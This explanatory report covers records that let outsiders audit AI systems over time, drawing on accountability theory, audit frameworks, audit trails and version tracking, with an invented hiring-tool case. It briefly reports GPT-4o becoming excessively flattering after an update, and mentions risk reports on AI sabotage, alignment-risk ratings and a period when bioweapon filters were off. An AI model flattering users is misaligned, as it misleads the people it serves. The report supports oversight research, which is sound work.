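# Transparency records for external auditing of AI systems over time

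## What are transparency records, and how do they differ from internal ones?

A transparency record is a document or log that an AI developer keeps so that people outside the company can examine one of its systems. Some are public, but others go only to a regulator, an auditor or a few vetted researchers, usually because they contain trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the system. An internal governance record is for the developer's own staff, managers and board, who use it to run and check their work. In accountability theory, a transparency record helps an actor (the developer) explain its conduct to a forum outside the company (whoever may question and judge it).

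Much AI documentation was first written for internal use. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), a paper on public trust in AI, noted that developers had generally not written their documentation for external auditing, and that compliance with guidelines on trustworthy AI was voluntary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published material is not enough to determine whether the most capable systems are safe, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", which requires someone to have recorded and kept that information.

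### Records about a system and records from it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) sorts records by where they come from. Records about the system document how people designed, trained, tested, approved and changed it, and largely set out what should happen. Records from the system are logs that the software produces as it runs, and they show what did happen, including inputs, outputs, errors and calls to other software tools. An investigator needs both kinds. For example, test results may show that a model performed well before release, while the usage logs show customers giving it a kind of document that nobody had tested it on.

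The best-known records about AI systems are published, and the oldest common format covers datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected it, and whether the people in it consented. The paper says explicitly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so an auditor still has to check the creators' answers.

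In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar sheet for trained models. A one- to two-page model card would list the model's version, its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its performance broken down by characteristics such as age or skin type. Companies could still withhold proprietary training techniques.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* presented a prototype system card that explained how several models combine in one product. The name now usually refers to the long report that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) publishes alongside a new model, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*,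 a review on the LessWrong forum. The developer is also the main tester. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators' findings fed into its risk judgments and launch decision.

Developers also keep internal records that are less polished than the published formats. A training configuration lists the settings of a training run, ideally in enough detail for someone to repeat it. A release approval records who agreed to put a model into use, and on what conditions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, find that the tools engineers use to track their experiments capture the technical settings well but often omit the approvals and the reasons for them. They propose an audit trail, a time-ordered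 record of events and decisions that lets a reader reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. They argue that model cards and system cards cannot do this because each one summarises a system at a single moment.

The usage log is the basic system record. An incident report is partly a system record and partly a staff record, because staff write it but draw much of their evidence from logs.

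### Internal auditors, hired auditors and independent researchers

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

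Researchers have not agreed on what to call different kinds of auditors. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human-rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a third-party audit. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), it would be a second-party audit, because the auditor worked under contract to the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would class the non-profit as an external auditor, while *AI auditing* (2024) would class it as internal, because it counts anyone with a contract as internal. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and advise readers to look at who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

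This report distinguishes three arrangements. In an internal audit, the developer's own employees check its work. An external auditor is a person or body independent of the developer that checks its claims or conduct against a standard. The developer often pays this auditor, which strains that independence, so Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. An independent researcher is an outsider who studies a system without being paid by the developer or acting for a regulator. This group includes academics and journalists, such as those at ProPublica who found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Verma and colleagues call that investigation an audit. Raji and colleagues credit such work with some of the field's most striking findings but note that people don't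 conventionally count it as auditing.

The three groups depend on records to very different degrees. An internal auditor who finds a gap in a file can ask a colleague about it. SMACTR, a well-known framework for internal audits, assumes that the auditor has access to the design documents, the engineers and the company's risk-assessment process. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an audit done from outside the company. The researchers had part of the social network's code but no access to its engineers or undisclosed settings. Among other things, they produced a list of the points where they could trace no further. A hired auditor falls somewhere between, with whatever access the contract grants.

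### Why the records have to last

AI systems change often. Anthropic dated its card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks later. Even within the life of one model, developers adjust the software around it and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding can therefore become misleading "within days or weeks". By the time someone asks what a system did last year, the system has usually changed.

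Employees also leave, taking with them facts that no test can recover. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) points out that documentation passes an organisation's knowledge on to new employees, and that it matters most when auditors examine governance, since nobody can get that information by analysing the system. A researcher with a stored copy of a model can run it again and watch how it behaves, but cannot learn from it who approved the release or what objections they heard.

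Harms often come to light late. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a product that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings it ran with, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. They write that in many companies these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

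Disclosure took longer in a real case involving Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of it from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, fifteen months after the gap began. Any outsider who wants to study the episode depends on what Anthropic logged at the time.

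### The two kinds of record compared

| | Transparency record | Internal governance record |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Regulators, external auditors, independent researchers, sometimes the public | Engineers, managers, internal auditors, the board |
| Purpose | To let outsiders test the developer's claims and conduct | To run, improve and approve the work, and to manage the company's own risks |
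| What it includes | Selected facts, with enough context for a stranger to follow | Working detail, often in shorthand that only colleagues understand |
| Who may edit it | The developer, ideally with every change dated and visible | Staff with access, often without giving reasons |
| How long it lasts | Ideally, through the system's use and for some years afterwards | As long as the company finds it useful, unless a law sets a period |
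| Who can demand it | Whoever a law, a contract or a published promise names | Management and the board; outsiders mostly through a court or regulator |
| How it typically fails | It omits awkward or secret matters, goes stale, or grows too long to read | It lies scattered across tools, with decisions and reasons left unwritten |

These are typical cases, and many real documents differ from them. The two kinds of record differ fairly clearly in purpose. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74 per cent of practitioners said that their organisations keep records to monitor or improve a system's performance, which is an internal aim.

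Editing is less clear-cut, because developers keep revising documents after publishing them. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card originally rated alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully against its developer's intentions) as "low". According to the card's changelog, Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match a later section. A researcher who saved the card on the day of release therefore has a different rating from one who downloaded it in July, and only the changelog explains the difference. An earlier entry records that Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models with a previous set of safeguards, but it does not include the footnote's wording. OpenAI (2026) keeps similar dated notes on its card for GPT-6 Astra.

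In *AI System Documentation* (2024), NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, agreed with commenters that developers should keep documentation while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterward. Among the commenters, the law firm DLA Piper suggested three years, and a group of music-industry bodies wanted at least seven.

The power to demand a record is often weaker than it looks. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models in the summer of 2026, it said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the three incidents found were the only ones. The letter lists these among the questions the company had failed to answer fully the first time.

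Published records and internal ones also go wrong in different ways. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs, but over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability, or how far people can understand why the model produces a given output. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for standardising reports of AI tests, a report can score well on completeness and still omit information that exists only in the records of how the testers worked. Published records can also be too long for readers to finish. The LessWrong reviewer of the 319-page card admitted to skipping parts of it.

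Failures in internal records are harder to notice. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system don't think to record the organisational side of their work, perhaps because they don't realise it will matter to anyone later.

### One document, both purposes

A document's format doesn't determine whether it is a transparency record or an internal one. Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet both for a dataset's creators, who were to reflect on their choices as they filled it in, and for the dataset's later users. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided not to make generally available, has a section on how the company reached that decision, which would ordinarily be discussed only in internal memos.

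Sometimes a record has both an internal and a public version. Anthropic removed some passages from the public copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, citing misuse and commercial secrecy. Its internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees could read the full text, and the company said it would show the missing passages to some external reviewers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had similar access to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review of the report.

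That draft was an internal governance record until METR read it. It then served as a transparency record for METR but stayed internal for everyone else. The two kinds of record therefore differ mainly in how people use them and in the guarantees they come with. An email approving a release can serve an outside investigator well if the investigator can obtain it years later and has good reason to believe that nobody has altered it.

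### An invented case: the hiring tool

In March 2028 a company releases a hiring tool in the EU. Verma and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. The tool runs on a general-purpose model, and the company withdraws the tool in March 2030. In 2034 researchers ask whether the tool treated older applicants unfairly.

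## Why would keeping records make a developer accountable?

Suppose the company behind the hiring tool kept everything, and the researchers get all of it in 2034: training settings, test results, release approvals and two years of usage logs. They find that the tool marked down applicants over fifty, and publish this. The company could compensate the applicants, or it could say nothing and wait for public attention to fade. The records let the researchers discover the problem, but they don't oblige the company to answer for it. Holding the company accountable also requires someone with the right to question it and the power to impose consequences if its answers are inadequate.

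### Bovens's model of accountability

Much of the research on accountable AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made property holders declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Accountability now usually means that authorities answer to citizens instead.

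Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify some conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge it. It runs in steps, which the hiring tool can illustrate:

1. The actor informs the forum about what it did and with what results, and after a failure it also gives its reasons. A regulator asks how the company tested the tool, and the company sends its test reports.
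2. The forum questions the actor. The regulator notices that no test covered applicants over fifty and asks why.
3. The forum judges the conduct. The regulator decides that the company should have run such a test before release.
4. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to compensate applicants, or bad publicity.

Each step requires something different from the records. A company can meet a request for information with documents it has chosen and tidied. Answering questions is harder, because the regulator may ask about things the company never thought to write up, or preferred not to. To judge the release fairly, the regulator needs to know what the company knew in March 2028. It also needs to know who made the decision, so that it can penalise the right party.

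Under this definition, publishing information isn't enough to make an actor accountable. Bovens calls transparency a very important prerequisite for accountability, but points out that it doesn't necessarily lead any particular forum to scrutinise the actor. A system card on a developer's website gives an interested forum information to examine.

Scholars disagree about the last step. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens insists that the actor must at least risk some consequence. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress for people. Lindberg, a political scientist, objects that "sanction" never meant only punishment, and that describing accountability in terms of actors and forums blurs the difference between it and other limits on power. Bovens does distinguish accountability from control, since an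 order or a financial incentive can direct someone's conduct without requiring them to explain it. By that reasoning, a law that makes developers keep logs is a form of control, and accountability starts when somebody reads the logs and asks about them.

### Three reasons for wanting it

Bovens finds three main reasons in the literature for wanting accountability, and he gives a test for each. He had governments in mind, so the tests need some adapting to apply to a company.

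One reason is democratic control, which depends on whether elected bodies can monitor those who exercise power, evaluate them and get them to change their conduct. A private developer holds no public office, but legislators write the rules it works under and public agencies buy its systems. Legislators need a record they can understand and compare from year to year, since raw logs are of little use to them. The record should cover what the developer promised, what went wrong, and how many people were affected.

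Another purpose of accountability is to prevent the abuse of power, an idea that Bovens traces to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists. Here he asks whether the forum has enough investigative power to uncover misconduct and strong enough penalties to deter it. Because the company may have something to hide, the forum needs records of who authorised a release, who objected and which rules the company waived, and the right to demand those records even if the company doesn't want to hand them over.

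The remaining reason is learning. By this standard, the arrangement works if it gives an organisation the feedback and incentives to improve. This requires candid records of failure, including near misses, tests that went badly, and wrong predictions. An engineer will probably write more frankly for a colleague who wants to fix the problem than for a prosecutor.

These aims can conflict. Bovens warns that too much emphasis on policing integrity can make organisations focus on procedure, leaving them less reflective and less effective. A developer that writes every document with a lawsuit in mind may learn very little from its files, even if they protect it well.

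### Inside the company

Within a company, engineers answer to managers, managers to executives, and executives to the board. Economists and political scientists analyse such chains with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a board, delegates work to an agent, such as an executive, who knows more about how the work is going and may have different aims. The agent may cut corners because the principal is unlikely to notice, a problem known as moral hazard. The principal can monitor the agent and attach rewards or penalties to what it finds. A manager plays both roles, as the engineers' principal and the executives' agent.

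Records help make a developer accountable by raising the chance that a skipped test is discovered. Suppose a product team would gain *g* by skipping a fairness test, the board would find out with probability *p*, and the team would then lose *L*. A team that cares only about its own gain will run the test if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $100,000, a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a loss of $500,000, the expected loss is only $50,000, so the team skips the test. If better release records raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected loss rises to $250,000 and the team runs it. Records don't change *L*, however. If the board doesn't mind skipped tests, *L* is zero and even perfect records will not change the team's behaviour. The calculation also leaves out that real engineers care about doing their jobs properly.

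The SMACTR internal audit framework is meant to find such problems before a product launches. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues drew on practices in aviation, medical devices and finance to develop it. It is named after its five stages, each of which produces documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment |
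| Mapping | Find out who is building what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team's documentation exists | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank risks by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on what to fix | Plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report |

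The list of possible failures follows a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team asks how each part of a design could go wrong and decides which failures matter most. The design history file comes from medicine, where US law requires device makers to document their design process, including reviews, tests and changes, and to keep the evidence together. Raji and colleagues want AI developers to keep a similar file so that a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions. They call the documents that build up along the way a "transparency trail".

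The paper illustrates the framework with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The datasheet for the training images shows that 77.8 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and testing finds that the detector works less well for some under-represented groups. The auditors could suggest retraining it on more varied faces and leaving the feature off until a customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the company might delay or cancel the project. Because both clients are invented, the paper shows how an audit would proceed but does not measure whether such audits prevent harm.

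Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. The auditors also judge a product against the company's own declared principles, which may be vague or undemanding. When documents are missing, the auditors can have the product team write them afterward. That helps staff who need the information now, but someone reading the file years later could mistake a reconstruction for evidence of what the team knew at the time.

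If the hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, they are harmed but the company may lose nothing, and better auditing can't change that. The internal chain protects these applicants only as far as the board cares about them or fears somebody outside who does. Raji and colleagues therefore present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because the audits generate documents that third parties can use. In practice, companies rarely share the results, as Verma and colleagues note.

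### Outside the company

Principal-agent theory fits outside scrutiny less well. A court that hears a rejected applicant's claim never hired the developer or delegated anything to it. Bovens allows for this, because in his model a forum doesn't have to be a principal, and its authority can come from a law, a profession or moral pressure. He lists at least five kinds of forum. They ask for different information and apply different standards, which he calls the problem of many eyes. For the hiring tool, they might look like this:

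| Kind of accountability | Forum | What it would look for in the records | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | A parliamentary committee | The scale of the harm, and whether the existing rules failed | Hold hearings, change the law |
| Legal | A court | How the tool scored this applicant, and what the company knew | Award damages |
| Administrative | A regulator or public auditor | Whether the company met its legal duties | Issue fines or orders if the law allows, or otherwise report to a body that can |
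| Professional | Other engineers and their associations | Whether the testing met the standards of the field | Criticise, or discipline members where a profession has that power |
| Social | Researchers, journalists, applicants' groups | Patterns across many applicants | Publicise the problem, put pressure on customers |

In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and Zweig consider how a forum could question a developer whose software changes every few weeks, when regular meetings would be impractical. They suggest that the two sides communicate through documents and tests. The developer explains its choices in writing, and the forum gets access to the system to try its own examples. If a developer reports that its system classifies 95 per cent of cases correctly, the forum can check that figure by running cases with known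 answers.

Hauer and colleagues think a forum can judge very little from documents alone. Access to source code isn't enough either, because a trained model's behaviour also depends on the training data, the settings, and sometimes the order in which the developer fed in the data. Their paper covers systems that score or sort people and things, such as hiring tools, but not ones that generate text or images.

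This arrangement becomes weaker over time. By 2034, nobody can test the hiring tool unless somebody has kept a working copy, and many of its engineers will have left the company. Auditors then have to answer their questions from documents the company wrote before anyone had thought of those questions.

### Finding who is responsible

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the problem of many hands, which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for it. Committees revise a policy, and the people who proposed an idea have often left before it fails. Bovens calls the result an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which teams often assemble from parts that other people wrote.

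Several organizations shaped the hiring tool too. One company trained the general-purpose model, another built the tool on top of it, and each employer chose the score below which it would reject applicants. If older people lost out, any of the three could have caused it, or their choices could have combined to cause it.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation responsible, which spares them much of the work of finding out who did what. Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest when it comes to punishment, but it requires evidence of each person's part, which an approval recorded as "the launch team agreed" would not provide.

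Traceability, a concept from engineering, partly answers this question. An international software standard defines it as the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. In aviation software, for example, engineers link each requirement to its source and to the design. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) broadens the idea to cover how a system worked, why people built it and how they made decisions about it. With good traceability, an investigator could start with one rejected application and trace it back to the version of the model, the data behind it, its intended purpose and the manager who approved it.

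Records can be completely linked and still document a bad decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper about software that AI agents write and humans approve, therefore proposes also checking whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision. For example, if the hiring tool's release approval links correctly to a test report in which the tool performed badly for applicants over fifty, the company can trace the release but can't justify it.

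Cobbe and colleagues instead draw on English administrative law, which courts use to check the decisions of public bodies. Judges in these cases mostly examine how an official reached a decision, rather than whether it was the right one. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. They can do this without knowing what the official was thinking. Similarly, a reviewer can examine an AI-assisted decision without understanding how the model works internally, by asking which factors the designers chose, what data they used for training, what information about this applicant was entered, and what the employer did with the score.

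Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its records make this kind of examination possible from the first decision to commission the system through to its effects and any later investigation. Records should be relevant to the forum that will use them, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the scrutiny required, and comprehensible to the reader. Cobbe and colleagues don't want companies to record everything, because too much material can hide what matters, whether or not a company intends this, and indiscriminate recording creates a risk of surveillance. Patchy records can also mislead by making a problem seem to lie in the one part of the process that someone documented.

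Reviewing only the process can miss an unfair result, since a company can follow every step properly and still produce one. English courts make an exception for discrimination, where they look at the substance of a decision. The researchers in 2034 would need to do the same, so they would need the tool's scores as well as the paperwork on how the company built it.

### Does transparency lead to accountability?

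Several scholars doubt that making information available changes how powerful organisations behave. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguishes "clear" transparency, which provides reliable information about how an institution behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which releases information that doesn't reveal this. He also distinguishes "soft" accountability, where an institution has to give answers, from "hard" accountability, where it faces consequences. Clear information doesn't guarantee consequences. Fox argues that publicity relies on shame, so it may not affect the shameless. For example, a company that sells hiring software to employers might well withstand the anger of job applicants, because they aren't its customers.

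The best reply is that consequences seldom come without information. Zúñiga (2018), in *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, a review for an anti-corruption helpdesk, reports that transparency is a precondition for accountability in some of the cases researchers have studied. This is compatible with Fox's view, since a precondition may not be enough by itself. Records can also have an effect before anyone reads them. Bovens observes that people often adjust their conduct because they expect a forum to judge it. A manager who knows that a regulator could read the release approval may think harder before signing it, but only if the manager believes that someone will look.

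Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) challenges the assumption that people who can see a system will understand it and be able to govern it. Ananny and Crawford describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and ask whether opening the "black box" would ever be sufficient. A rejected applicant who received a full copy of the hiring model would have billions of numbers but no explanation. Even an expert who understood the model might miss the cause if the problem came from how employers used the scores.

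This criticism applies most strongly to proposals for publishing code or models. Ananny and Crawford themselves recommend looking across a system, at the people and technology together, instead of only inside it, and Cobbe and colleagues cite them in support of reviewability. Records of purposes, approvals and uses can therefore answer much of the criticism, but not all of it, because readers still have to make sense of the records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a user study of privacy disclosures, which found that a disclosure's structure affected whether it achieved its purpose. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019) makes the wider point in its subtitle, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

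Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, raised a different worry in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that audits can reassure people without giving them much information about the work itself. Auditors often examine an organisation's systems for checking its own work, and the organisation then reshapes itself around what auditors can examine. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Chappidi and colleagues call such reshaping "accountability capture". Some practitioners in their survey described colleagues who had adjusted or even falsified records, though most of the practitioners who had noticed a change thought it was for the better.

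### Audit-washing

The problem Power worried about is now called "audit-washing." The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term for cases where an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is meeting norms or laws, so the company gets credit for scrutiny without having done the work.

One of its examples concerns Google. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though it had lost several court rulings during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment's judgement was nearly worthless to the regulator because such assessments measure a company against its own goals, whereas a full audit would apply standards set by someone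 else.

Facebook's civil rights audit went wrong at a later step, because nobody could make the company adopt all of the auditors' proposals. Under pressure from Congress and campaigners, Facebook hired two outsiders to lead the audit: Laura Murphy, a former official at the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In July 2020 they delivered a severe 89-page report that called some of Facebook's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors showed independence, but criticises the lack of agreed standards and of any means of enforcement.

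Both cases support Power's argument, but they also suggest remedies, such as setting the standard in advance, choosing an auditor who doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and deciding what happens if the company fails the audit. Aviation offers some hope. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, in an industry with a long tradition of auditable processes. They attribute this rate to decades of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators, so auditing alone doesn't explain it. They also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against complacency.

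Paperwork is probably a weaker check on AI developers than on aircraft makers. When an aircraft maker's paperwork is wrong, the error may eventually cause a crash, which everyone notices and investigators can examine. A hiring tool that scores older people too low produces only scattered rejections, and each applicant may assume that someone better got the job. An auditor who reads only the company's policies would have no reason to suspect a problem. Auditors of such systems therefore need to check the paperwork against logs of what the system did.

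### What a forum needs

Records make a developer accountable only if a forum has access to them, the skill to interpret them, and the power to impose consequences. One body rarely has all three. The researchers in 2034 may have the skill, and access if someone grants it, but they can't impose fines. A regulator may be able to demand records and impose fines but have no staff who can analyse two years of scores.

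Researchers and regulators can make up for each other's weaknesses. Bovens describes audit offices and ombudsmen that can't enforce their findings but report to a minister or parliament that can, an arrangement he calls diagonal accountability. Researchers could pass their findings to a regulator in the same way. This works only if the regulator can obtain the same records and confirm the result, because a company facing a penalty will dispute an analysis that nobody can repeat.

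Accountability also depends on whose interests the forum serves. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, regards transparency as useful only insofar as it serves accountability, and argues that those who build and run AI systems must answer for them in ways that serve the people affected. A board may have full access to the records, expert staff and the power to dismiss executives, and still decide that unfair rejections are not its problem. The applicants would then depend on a court or regulator, and by 2034 the deadline for bringing a claim may have passed. The researchers' findings could still lead customers to leave or legislators to change the rules, but the rejected applicants might get nothing.

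## What must be recorded to reconstruct an AI system years later?

The researchers in 2034 will need more than usage logs to reconstruct the tool. A log might show that the tool gave an applicant 41 points out of 100 on 12 November 2029, but not which instructions it was following that day or who had approved them.

### An audit trail from training data to monitoring

Ojewale and colleagues set out what an audit trail should contain at each stage of building and running a large language model. Their design pairs technical events with the decisions people made about them.

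| Stage | Technical events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The source, licence and collection method of each part of the data; the filtering rules; the resulting dataset version | Exceptions made for particular sources |
| Training | Settings detailed enough to repeat the run; an identifier for each released version of the model | Permission to start a large run; which versions to release, and under what licence |
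| Choice of base model | The exact model and version, how the team obtained it, and the terms of use | Intended and excluded uses; who owns the project; who let it go ahead |
| Adaptation | Versions of the fine-tuning data, instructions, searchable documents, tools and safety rules | Approval to use that data |
| Evaluation | Results, the test data and scripts behind them, and known gaps | Who judged the system ready, for what use, and on what conditions |
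| Deployment | What went live, where and when, with which settings | Who approved the launch; whether it was a pilot; who may change or withdraw the system |
| Monitoring | Amount of use, repeated checks, alarms, incidents | Who handled a complaint, what evidence they consulted, and what they did about it |

Some developers already publish much of the information in the first two rows. The makers of OLMo, an open model, documented what its training data contained, how they filtered it, and the training settings. The third row applies to companies that build on someone else's model, as the hiring company did. Ojewale and colleagues treat the choice of a base model as a governance decision because the project inherits that model's limitations and its supplier's terms, and the supplier may later change either.

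The decisions in the right-hand column are approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval permits an action, such as a launch. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or a limited use. An attestation is a statement that someone stands behind, for example that a licence permits the use of a dataset. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the exact model or dataset covered, and links to the supporting evidence.

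These entries are most useful when they sit in the same timeline as the technical ones. Suppose the hiring company ran its fairness tests on 3 March 2028 and, two days later, a manager signed a waiver that allowed the launch without an age test, provided that the team ran one within 90 days. The tool went live on 6 March, and the trail contains no age test. An auditor who reads the entries together can see that the company knew about the gap and let the deadline pass. An auditor who saw only the technical entries could mistake the missing test for an oversight, while one who saw only the waiver might assume that the team had run the test on time.

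Decisions also rest on assumptions that investigators can later check against logs. Ojewale and colleagues imagine an assistant that drafts visit notes for doctors. The hospital group's leaders approve a limited rollout, assuming that doctors will review and edit every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often when the doctor had used the assistant. Besides the versions and approvals, investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged, since the leaders had assumed they would edit every one.

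In that example a vendor trained the assistant and the hospital group deployed it, so each has only part of the history. Ojewale and colleagues propose that all entries share a few fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A vendor that won't share its training records could still publish a signed reference to an entry, which the hospital's auditors could match with their own records. An industry could add its own rules to the format, such as requiring an approval to be recorded before any launch.

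### What the open-source version shows

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small program, `llm-audit-trail`, that implements part of the design. Engineers add it to a training script with a few lines of code, and it records the settings, the start and end of training, and the test results along the way. Another component logs each request before it reaches the running model. Managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a text form, without touching the engineers' code. Everything goes into one file. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a checking program can detect later changes.

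The program shows that engineers' events and managers' decisions can share one timeline without much change to how either group works. But it is a demonstration with a short sample log. A busy system could generate millions of entries and involve several models and databases at once, and Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would need more tools to search and summarise the entries. They leave to future studies how auditors and regulators would use such a trail and whether having one changes what developers do.

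The program also omits the full text of requests and responses, which the 2034 researchers would need. To protect privacy and save space, it stores only a fingerprint of each, plus a short preview if the developer wants one. If somebody produced an old job application, the researchers could use the fingerprint to confirm that the tool had received exactly that text. But nobody could recover the application from the fingerprint, so the company would need to keep a fuller log elsewhere for as long as it keeps the trail.

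The form for managers is also weak, because it can require a reason for every approval but would accept "meets requirements" as one. Even candid records establish only the order of events. If complaints began a week after a change of instructions, someone still has to work out whether the change caused them.

### Why a model's name is not enough

A system's version identity is the exact combination of model, instructions, tools, filters and settings in use at a given moment. The product name rarely identifies that combination. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives several examples of systems that changed while keeping their names.

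An AI system's behavior can change when its developer updates the model or edits the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. GPT-4o became excessively flattering after OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company traced to a change in the system prompt. Anthropic made a more routine change in September 2024, when it added instructions telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet how to respond to questions about news from after its training. Changing a system prompt doesn't require retraining, so a researcher who had saved only the model would find no trace of the change.

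For the hiring tool, a full version identity would cover:

- the base model, down to the exact release, and any further training on top of it
- the system prompt and the template into which the tool inserted each application
- the documents the tool could search, such as job descriptions, as they stood that day
- the other software it could call, with version numbers and permissions
- the filters on what went in and what came out
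- settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers
- the code that connected all of these.

Suppose that over two years the company changes the base model three times, the instructions twelve times and the filters five times, each on a different day. Counting the original, the tool has had 21 versions but only four base models. If the log identifies each score only by the base model's name, the researchers can't tell apart versions that may have treated people differently.

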